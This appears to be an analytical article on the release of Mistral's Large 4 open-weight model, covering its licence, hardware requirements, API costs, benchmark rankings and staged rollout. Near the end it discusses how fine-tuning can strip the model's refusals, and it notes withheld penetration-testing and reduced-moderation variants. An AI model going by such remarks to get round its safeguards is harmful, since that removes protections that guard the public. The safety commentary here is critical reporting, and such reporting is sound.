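Users of the released model can choose how long it reasons before answering. Mistral recommends the low mode for simple tasks, medium for everyday work and high for hard problems that need precision. High is the default, so a company that doesn't change the setting pays for the longest reasoning even on simple tasks.

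The low mode replaces an older setting called "None". Software that relied on "None" for quick, cheap answers may need changes, and it could cost more to run if the low mode produces reasoning, which "None" did not.

Customers moving from Large 3 also have to check the temperature setting, which controls how often a model picks a token other than the likeliest one. Mistral advised users of Large 3 to keep it below 0.1 for everyday and production work. For Large 4 it recommends 1.0 in all three modes, according to Unsloth. A company that changes only the model's name in its software could get worse results than Mistral's tests suggest.

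### What the licence says

Mistral released the weights under the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, its own modified version of the MIT licence. The opening grant allows anyone to use, copy, alter, redistribute and further train the model free of charge, including for commercial purposes.

One of the grant's two conditions comes from the ordinary MIT licence and requires anyone who passes on the model to include the copyright notice and the licence text. Unsloth includes both with its compressed versions, and their download page, *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*, carries the Mistral licence. A hosting company therefore can't avoid Mistral's terms by getting the model from Unsloth.

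Mistral added the other condition, which requires a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, either itself or through an affiliate, to get a separate commercial licence from Mistral before using the model commercially. Model as a service means giving third parties access to the model through an API or a hosted endpoint (an address to which their software sends requests), with meaningful control over the inputs, the settings or the training data. The definition excludes products that build the model into particular features and services that only pass requests to a model that another company runs.

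日本時事新聞 lists only these two conditions, so the licence apparently doesn't forbid hacking or any other harmful use. Someone who used Large 4 to attack a hospital would break the law but probably not the licence. The hosting condition protects Mistral's income and has little to do with safety.

Maier calls the licence "open with an asterisk" and a reasonable business choice, but not open source in the strict sense. The last point is correct under the Open Source Definition, the standard that much of the software industry uses, because the definition doesn't let a licence exclude a particular line of business.

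### Three companies under the licence

Suppose a bank runs Large 4 on its own servers so that staff can search internal documents and write code. It needs no separate licence, regardless of how many employees use the model or how much money it saves. The bank can also fine-tune the model on its own records and keep the result private, since the reported terms don't require it to publish an altered version.

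The mention of affiliates complicates this for a large group. A telecoms company may want Large 4 for its own call centres while its cloud subsidiary sells access to hosted models. The subsidiary's sales of other models don't matter if "the model" in the definition means only Large 4, but if the definition covers hosted models in general, the whole group could need a licence before its call centres can use it. Cornelißen and 日本時事新聞 both conclude that internal use is free. That is surely right for an ordinary bank, but a group with a hosting business should ask Mistral first.

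A software firm that sells an accounting program has an easier case if it uses Large 4 for one feature. The customer uploads an invoice and clicks a button, and the model extracts the supplier, amount and due date. The firm has written the instructions and decided what the model returns. The exclusion for particular features covers this, so the firm can charge for the program without paying Mistral.

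A cloud host of any size needs a separate licence to sell an endpoint for Large 4. Its customers write their own requests, choose the settings and build whatever they like on top, which is what the definition describes. If the host only rents out servers, and a customer installs and runs Large 4 on one of them, the customer is using the model, so the host probably needs no licence.

OpenRouter and Microsoft Foundry, which both offer Large 4, illustrate the exclusion for passing on requests. OpenRouter mainly relays customers' requests to whichever company runs the model, so it should not need a licence for that, but the company running the model does need one.

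### When does a customer control the inputs?

The hard cases lie between the accounting feature and the endpoint. Cornelißen points out that the licence doesn't define "meaningful control over the inputs", and advises companies to ask Mistral before they build if their customers can write open-ended requests.

| Product that uses Large 4 | What the customer controls | Separate licence? |
|---|---|---|
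| Button that extracts data from an invoice | The document | No |
| Help chatbot for the accounting program | Any typed question, under the firm's instructions | Probably not |
| General assistant inside an office suite | Any request and any document | Unclear |
| Tool for building one's own AI agents | Requests, standing instructions and often settings | Probably yes |
| Hosted endpoint | Nearly everything | Yes |

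(The middle rows are a reading of the reported definition, and Mistral could disagree.)

Customers can type anything into the help chatbot, so in one sense they fully control the input. But the firm's software adds instructions to each message telling the model to discuss only the accounting program, and may block other topics. Whether the customer's control is "meaningful" could depend on how well those restrictions work. If customers can also get the chatbot to write marketing copy and Python scripts, the firm has come close to selling general access to Large 4 without intending to.

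One sensible test is whether a customer could replace a paid Mistral API account with the product. An endpoint could easily serve as a replacement, but the invoice button couldn't. The test fits the clause's apparent purpose, which is to stop other companies from reselling Mistral's main product, but the licence doesn't state this test, so a firm would be taking a risk by relying on it.

### Kimi K3's revenue threshold

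Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 also restricts some commercial users. According to Cornelißen, Moonshot requires a separate agreement only from companies whose group revenue reaches $20 million, and it requires very large products to show the model's name in their interface. Mistral sets no revenue threshold and does not require ordinary products to show the model's name.

A European host with $5 million in revenue could therefore sell access to Kimi K3 without asking Moonshot, but would need Mistral's agreement to sell access to Large 4. A software company with a very popular product would find Mistral's terms easier, because it wouldn't have to advertise the model to its users.

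This is somewhat awkward for Mistral's argument about sovereignty. Stock's point that nobody can cut off access to published weights holds for a company with its own hardware. A company that depends on a host must choose one that Mistral has licensed, unless a non-commercial host will serve it. The terms on which Mistral can end those licences aren't public. If Mistral stopped its own service, customers might have fewer alternative hosts than they would with a model under Apache 2.0, such as Large 3.

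### Who can run it

Most organisations will find the hardware a bigger obstacle than the licence. Reports seem to conflict on how many chips the model needs. Cornelißen cites eight B300 chips for the standard version and four GB300s for the compressed one. Stanciuc gives four B200s or B300s for the compressed version, and CodeReport Global describes official examples that spread either version over eight chips.

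The file sizes on Mistral's pages explain most of the difference. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that the standard version takes up 1.06 terabytes in FP8, a one-byte format. The compressed version takes up 610 gigabytes. It stores the experts in NVFP4, a four-bit format that Nvidia designed for its Blackwell chips, and keeps the other layers in FP8. It is slightly more than half the size of the standard version because of those FP8 layers and because NVFP4 also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights. Mistral reports no loss of accuracy on the tests it lists.

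A server also needs memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text the server has already processed so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users. Four chips are therefore roughly the minimum for the compressed version, and eight leave enough memory to serve many people.

| Server | Total memory | Standard version | Compressed version |
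|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × Nvidia B200 | 720 GB | Too small | Fits with little room |
| 4 × Nvidia B300 | about 1,050 GB | Just too small | Fits |
| 8 × Nvidia H200 | 1,128 GB | Almost no room for the cache | Has the memory, but the format targets newer chips |
| 8 × Nvidia B200 | 1,440 GB | Fits on paper | Fits |
| 8 × Nvidia B300 | 2,100 GB | Fits | Fits |
| 8 × AMD MI350X | up to 2,300 GB | Fits | Made for Nvidia chips |

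Buyers are most likely to misjudge the eight-H200 server, because its total memory looks sufficient. The guide for vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, lists the weights at about 128 GiB per chip when eight chips share them. That is 137 gigabytes in the units Nvidia uses, and an H200 has 141, which leaves far too little for the cache of a busy service. The guide uses two such servers, or 16 chips. Large 3 ran on one, so a company that bought eight H200s for it can't simply switch to the standard version of Large 4.

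Four B200s are also a tighter fit than press reports suggest. The official examples let the software use 85% of each chip's memory. On four B200s that comes to 612 gigabytes, only 2 gigabytes more than the weights need. Anyone using four would have to raise that limit and probably serve few users at a time.

Using the full advertised context window also takes a lot of hardware. Even on eight chips, the official example for the compressed version limits each request to 131,072 tokens, an eighth of the maximum, and handles at most 16 requests at once. A company that wants to put a million tokens of source code into one request will have to test whether its server can handle it.

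People with less hardware can use versions that Unsloth and others have compressed further. CodeReport Global mentions developers asking whether four H200s would be enough. Four H200s have 564 gigabytes of memory in total, which is too little for Unsloth's four-bit version (605 gigabytes) but enough for its largest three-bit version (493 gigabytes). That three-bit version picks the same next token as the original 96.6% of the time. The differences, about one in every 30 tokens, are often harmless in ordinary prose but can break a program.

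The API is also cheaper for most users. The lower price of $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens seems to have continued after the launch discount ended, since Digital Matters still gives the output price as $2.10 on 24 November. Digital Matters calculates that a rented eight-chip server would have to produce about 17,000 output tokens a second, day and night, to match that price. This implies a rent of roughly $93,000 a month.

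A company that sends the model long documents would break even at a lower output rate, because it would also avoid the API's input charges. If each output token came with ten uncached input tokens, the API would cost $9.10 per million output tokens, and the server would have to produce only about 3,900 output tokens a second to break even. But it would also have to process 39,000 input tokens a second, and few organisations have that much work for it around the clock. Digital Matters concludes that running the model in-house makes sense for data that can't leave the company's systems, but not as a way to save money.

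### What Mistral did not release

Mistral published the finished weights, the software settings needed to run them and the licence, but not the training data or the tasks it used for reinforcement learning. People can run and alter Large 4, but they can't retrain it from scratch or check what it was trained on. The training data summary that EU law requires contains much less information than the data itself.

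Digital Matters lists two versions from Mistral, both finished models rather than base models. A base model has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or refuse requests. Researchers often want one because it lets them see what later training changed. Without a base model, an attacker has to remove the refusals from a finished one, though this is a small obstacle for someone who can fine-tune a model of this size.

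Unsloth and ggml-org, the group behind the llama.cpp software for running models locally, offer a 2.1-terabyte version with two bytes per weight. According to ggml-org, this is the FP8 version converted to a larger format, so it is twice the size but no more precise.

Maier notes that the reduced-moderation version for vetted partners is not part of the open release. Mistral is also withholding the penetration-testing variant, which it will preview with companies such as Orange Cyberdefense, according to 日本時事新聞. The public can still try to build something similar by fine-tuning the weights.

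Mistral had not published the technical report by 2 November, four days after the release, when 日本時事新聞 wrote that it would appear soon. On 6 October, Mistral had promised to share details of the architecture and its post-training methods as it worked towards releasing the weights. Some of the architecture is now public, including the number of experts, but the post-training methods were still missing on 2 November. In a full report, Mistral could disclose how much computation it used, which would help settle whether the model crosses the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It could also give scores for both checkpoints under the same test conditions and state whether the outside testers ever worked with the final one.

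## How did outside testers and commentators judge the release?

Before Mistral published the weights, anyone with an API account could run the preview model on a standard set of tasks, grade its answers, and measure its speed and cost. Testers could not find out what hardware the model would need, what the licence would allow, or how the model would behave after retraining. They also could not be sure of getting the same result twice, because Mistral could change the model behind the API at any time.

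On 7 October, ModelIndex.ai's catalogue entry *Mistral Large 4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed a context window of 524,288 tokens, half that of the released model. Mistral may have served the preview with a shorter window, or the catalogue may have been wrong.

### A score of 38 for the preview model

Artificial Analysis combines the results of several tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. The preview model scored 38 on version 4.3.2 of the index, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from the day after the launch. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna also scored 38, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 39.

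The same report ranks Large 4 64th of 225 models, which probably makes it look worse than it was, because Artificial Analysis lists some models separately at each reasoning setting it tests. For example, the changelog in its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* has separate entries for GPT-6 Astra with low reasoning and with no reasoning.

In *Independent tests rank Mistral’s new trillion-parameter Large 4 the best AI model*, Downing (2026) reported on 9 October that the preview trailed open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, but was the best model from outside the United States and China. Mistral had claimed more in its announcement, which said the model was "significantly outperforming any open-weight model developed in the US or Europe".

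By 19 October this was no longer true on the overall index. Muse Spark Open, from the American company Meta, had 39 points, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 devancé d'un point par Muse Spark Open* (2026). (AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles, here from a report by the French site ActuIA, and no human reads them before publication. Its figures fit those from other sources, but small details deserve some caution.)

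The total doesn't show how much the two models differed on individual tests. Large 4 won five of the ten tests in the index, including Terminal-Bench (27% to 8%) and AutomationBench, a test of business workflows (60% to 50%). A company that wanted an agent to operate software would have had good reason to prefer Large 4.

The 27% is close to the 28% that Mistral gives as the preview's Terminal-Bench score, which comes from a private run by Artificial Analysis. The starting point for the 13-point gain that Mistral claims from further training therefore looks about right.

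### Why 38 and 26 are on different scales

The released model scored 26. Someone who saw only the two numbers might conclude that three more weeks of training had ruined the model. But Artificial Analysis had changed the index on 27 October, two days before Mistral published the weights. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026) reports what this did to the preview model:

| Model | Index version 4.3 | Index version 5 |
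|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| Muse Spark Open | 39 | 25 |
| Large 4, preview model | 38 | 25 |
| Large 4, released model | – | 26 |

The score therefore fell 13 points because of the new scale and rose one point with the further training. That one-point gain is uncertain, because the scores are whole numbers and Maier reports the 26 for version 5.0.1, a slight revision.

The one-point gain is consistent with the large improvement on Terminal-Bench, which makes up 10% of version 5 of the index. A 13-point improvement on that test would raise the total by 1.3 points. If the model improved that much in the index's own run, Terminal-Bench accounts for the whole rise, and the combined contribution of the other eight tests barely changed. Mistral's three weeks of reinforcement learning seem to have made the model better at a fairly narrow kind of work.

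Large 4 fell along with other open models. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points. Artificial Analysis (2026) explains in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* that 60% of the index now comes from tests with private questions or withheld answers. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, which may have inflated the open models' earlier scores.

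But Artificial Analysis also changed the index's subject matter. Terminal-Bench-Science, a new test of scientific research tasks, makes up 15% of the index. GPT-6 Astra scores 63% on it, which adds about 9.5 points to its index score, while most of the open models score under 10%, which adds less than 1.5. Weak scientific skills would produce such a gap even if no developer had trained on a public test, so the fall alone is poor evidence of contamination. Le Fil IA points out that private tests also require readers to trust the tester, since nobody else can check the questions.

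### What a task costs

Cost was the main early complaint about the model. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called it the preview's biggest flaw, and Nolan reported that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as similar open models. (Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task as a weighted average over the tasks in its index.)

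Large 4 used 200 million tokens to complete the whole index, compared with 110 million for Muse Spark Open. This cost $1,607 at Mistral's list price, compared with $1,183 for Muse. At the launch discount, Large 4 would have cost about $804, less than Muse.

The figures after the release are better for Mistral. Those for Large 4, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek come from Cornelißen, and the others from Artificial Analysis:

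| Model | Index version 5 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | $5.01 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | $0.60 |
| Large 4, released model | 26 | $2.06 |

Large 4 now costs less than half as much per task as GLM-5.3, partly because it uses fewer tokens (47% fewer on coding tasks, according to Mistral) and partly because Mistral has kept its API price near the discounted level. At the original list price, each task would cost about $4.

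DeepSeek's model still scores higher for less than a third of the cost. GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model, scores more than twice as high as Large 4 and costs about 38% less. A customer who only wants good answers at a low price has little reason to use Large 4 through the API. They would need another reason, such as control over the model, its speed or the ability to use it for security work. Artificial Analysis measured its speed at 161 tokens per second, and only two of the models it compared were faster.

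### Rankings that depend on the test setup

Mistral's launch materials ranked Large 4 first among open models on DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks, with 62%. GLM-5.3 had 61%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 57%, Qwen 3.8 Max 51% and Reflection's Beam 44%. Franzen traced the rivals' scores to more than one source. Those for GLM-5.3, Qwen and Beam match figures Reflection published. The DeepSeek score matches one that Artificial Analysis measured with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as the harness.

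The harness can determine how much of the code a model sees and what happens after a failed attempt, so the same weights can get quite different scores. Franzen found that DeepSWE's own leaderboard, which selects the best published configuration, differs from Mistral's chart.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A scores 62% in one harness and 60% in another, while model B scores 58% and 66%. Model A wins if both models must use the first harness, but model B wins if each model is judged by its best result. A common harness is fairer for comparing the models themselves, while the best configuration is closer to what a skilled customer would get. Using the best configuration also favours models that have been available for longer, because more people have had time to find a good setup for them. A one-point lead over GLM-5.3 means little when the scores come from different setups.

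The same problem affects a claim Mistral made on 29 October. Its chart for FrontierCode 2.0 shows Large 4 ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 19.7% to 19.3%. The test has 132 tasks, so the lead is about half a task. Two days earlier, Artificial Analysis had published a score of 28% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from three runs of every task in its own harness. Artificial Analysis may have tested a newer version of the DeepSeek model or let it reason for longer. Mistral's lead on this test is doubtful until somebody runs both models in the same setup.

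### What was the staging for?

Mistral presented the three-week preview partly as a precaution, and the model's cyber skills were a reason to red-team it. Artificial Analysis gave the preview 50% on its Cyber Index, but GLM-5.3 Flash, another open model, got the same score. The fixed release date is also hard to explain as caution. Franzen reports the testing but treats the staged rollout mainly as part of how Mistral positions the product.

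Mistral also called the model open before anyone could download the weights or read the licence, and other descriptions from that week were inconsistent. Deutscher (2026) used "open-source" in the headline of *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap*, then explained that the weights would follow later in the month. ModelIndex.ai's listing, which gave the licence as "Proprietary" and Mistral as the only provider, was more accurate for a customer on 7 October.

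Mistral's best reply is that it was open about the delay. It said in the first paragraph of its announcement when the weights would come, and it did release them. This is a good answer to any charge of deception, but customers still couldn't download the weights during the preview. Those who started building on it because of the label risked Mistral changing its mind or choosing a much stricter licence.

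The label also affects how far open models appear to trail closed ones. Artificial Analysis puts the gap between the best of each at 12 points, but this counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. When only downloadable models count as open, the gap is 26 points. Artificial Analysis gives both figures and clearly marks the unreleased weights, but its headline result uses the 12-point gap. Le Fil IA objects that this confuses the comparison, which seems right for companies that want to run a model themselves.

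Several journalists saw the release mainly as an attempt to use sovereignty as a selling point. Franzen wrote that Mistral was pitching a foundation that "enterprises and governments can eventually run and customize themselves". Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's ML4 as it bets on EU sovereignty* (2026) described a bet that European sovereignty can win customers. After the weights came out, Nolan likewise presented the model as an offer to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

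The sovereignty argument can be correct even if it helps Mistral's sales. Customers lost access to two Anthropic models in June, and Booz Allen, an American firm, gives customisation and control over where data stays as reasons to use Large 4. Maier adds the small example of the SAIR Foundation, which put Large 4 on Open Math OS after the release. This research workspace uses only open models so that its community can inspect them and keep control of its data. But the staged release did not itself increase sovereignty, because for 23 days users of the preview depended on Mistral's servers just as they would have depended on OpenAI's.

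Other coverage treated Large 4 as a Western answer to Chinese open models. Stanciuc described the launch as a challenge to China's lead, and Capelouto (2026), in *The West’s open-source AI race kicks into high gear*, counted it among several Western releases within about a week. Mistral encouraged this reading when Pierre Stock told Nolan that the release was "a turning point for Europe" because the continent could now build on its own foundation models rather than only making applications for other people's.

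On the new index, the released model scores one point above Muse Spark Open, so it may narrowly be the best Western open model. It is six points behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, and four behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Maier notes that Mistral's claim about models from "the US or Europe" leaves out the strongest open models, which are Chinese.

Mistral was probably motivated by caution, sales and competition together. Sales and competition explain the date of the announcement better than caution does, but caution better explains why Mistral gave security firms a less restricted model.

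### Which early doubts did the release settle?

On 6 October, Boero (2026) asked in *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* whether publishing the weights was a risky bet or a strategic masterstroke. Nobody outside Mistral could know then whether the weights would arrive on time or what people would be allowed to do with them.

The release settled both of those doubts. Lausson (2026), in *Mistral Large 4 est disponible en poids ouverts*, covered the publication as a promise kept. Cornelißen also judged that Mistral had met its deadline, and found the licence more generous than many had feared. The objection that the model had no public weights or licence no longer applied from 29 October. A narrower objection remains, that the restriction on hosting companies makes the model open-weight but not open source.

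The complaint about cost weakened but did not disappear, and the doubt about quality was largely confirmed. Cornelißen's headline describes the model as open, European and not in the lead. Maier, writing on 9 November, calls it mid-pack overall, tenth of 23 models in one comparison on the new index, but credits Mistral with a large improvement over its previous flagship.

Mistral's claim to have the best open model for coding is still in dispute. Nolan reports that Mistral said Large 4 narrowly beats every other open model on the Coding Agent Index. But in a post that day, Mistral wrote that the model was "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3, which it called the leading open-weight model on that index. Closed models were well ahead of both on the terminal tasks, where Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Large 4 scored 41%.

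### Comment on safety

Most press coverage was about whether Europe had caught up with China, how the model compared with GPT-6 Astra, and what it cost. Journalists often mentioned the red-teaming, but mainly as a stage before the weights could be downloaded, and paid much less attention to what the testers were supposed to find.

Maier made the most direct criticism of the safety claims, in a newsletter that also covers the model's size, test results and licence. The central point was that anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, which applied as much to the promised release on 6 October as to the actual one on 29 October. Publication did not settle the matter, because Mistral's new refusal figures were again for the unaltered model. But any laboratory with enough hardware can now fine-tune Large 4, measure how quickly the refusals disappear and publish the result, which no one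 outside Mistral could do with the preview.

Security practitioners instead asked whether the model is useful in their work. In its endorsement, Booz Allen doesn't address how much the model would help an attacker, though a consulting firm with government clients would be well placed to judge that. The state authorities that tested the preview should know more about this than anyone else outside Mistral, but Mistral reports none of their findings in its two main posts on the model.
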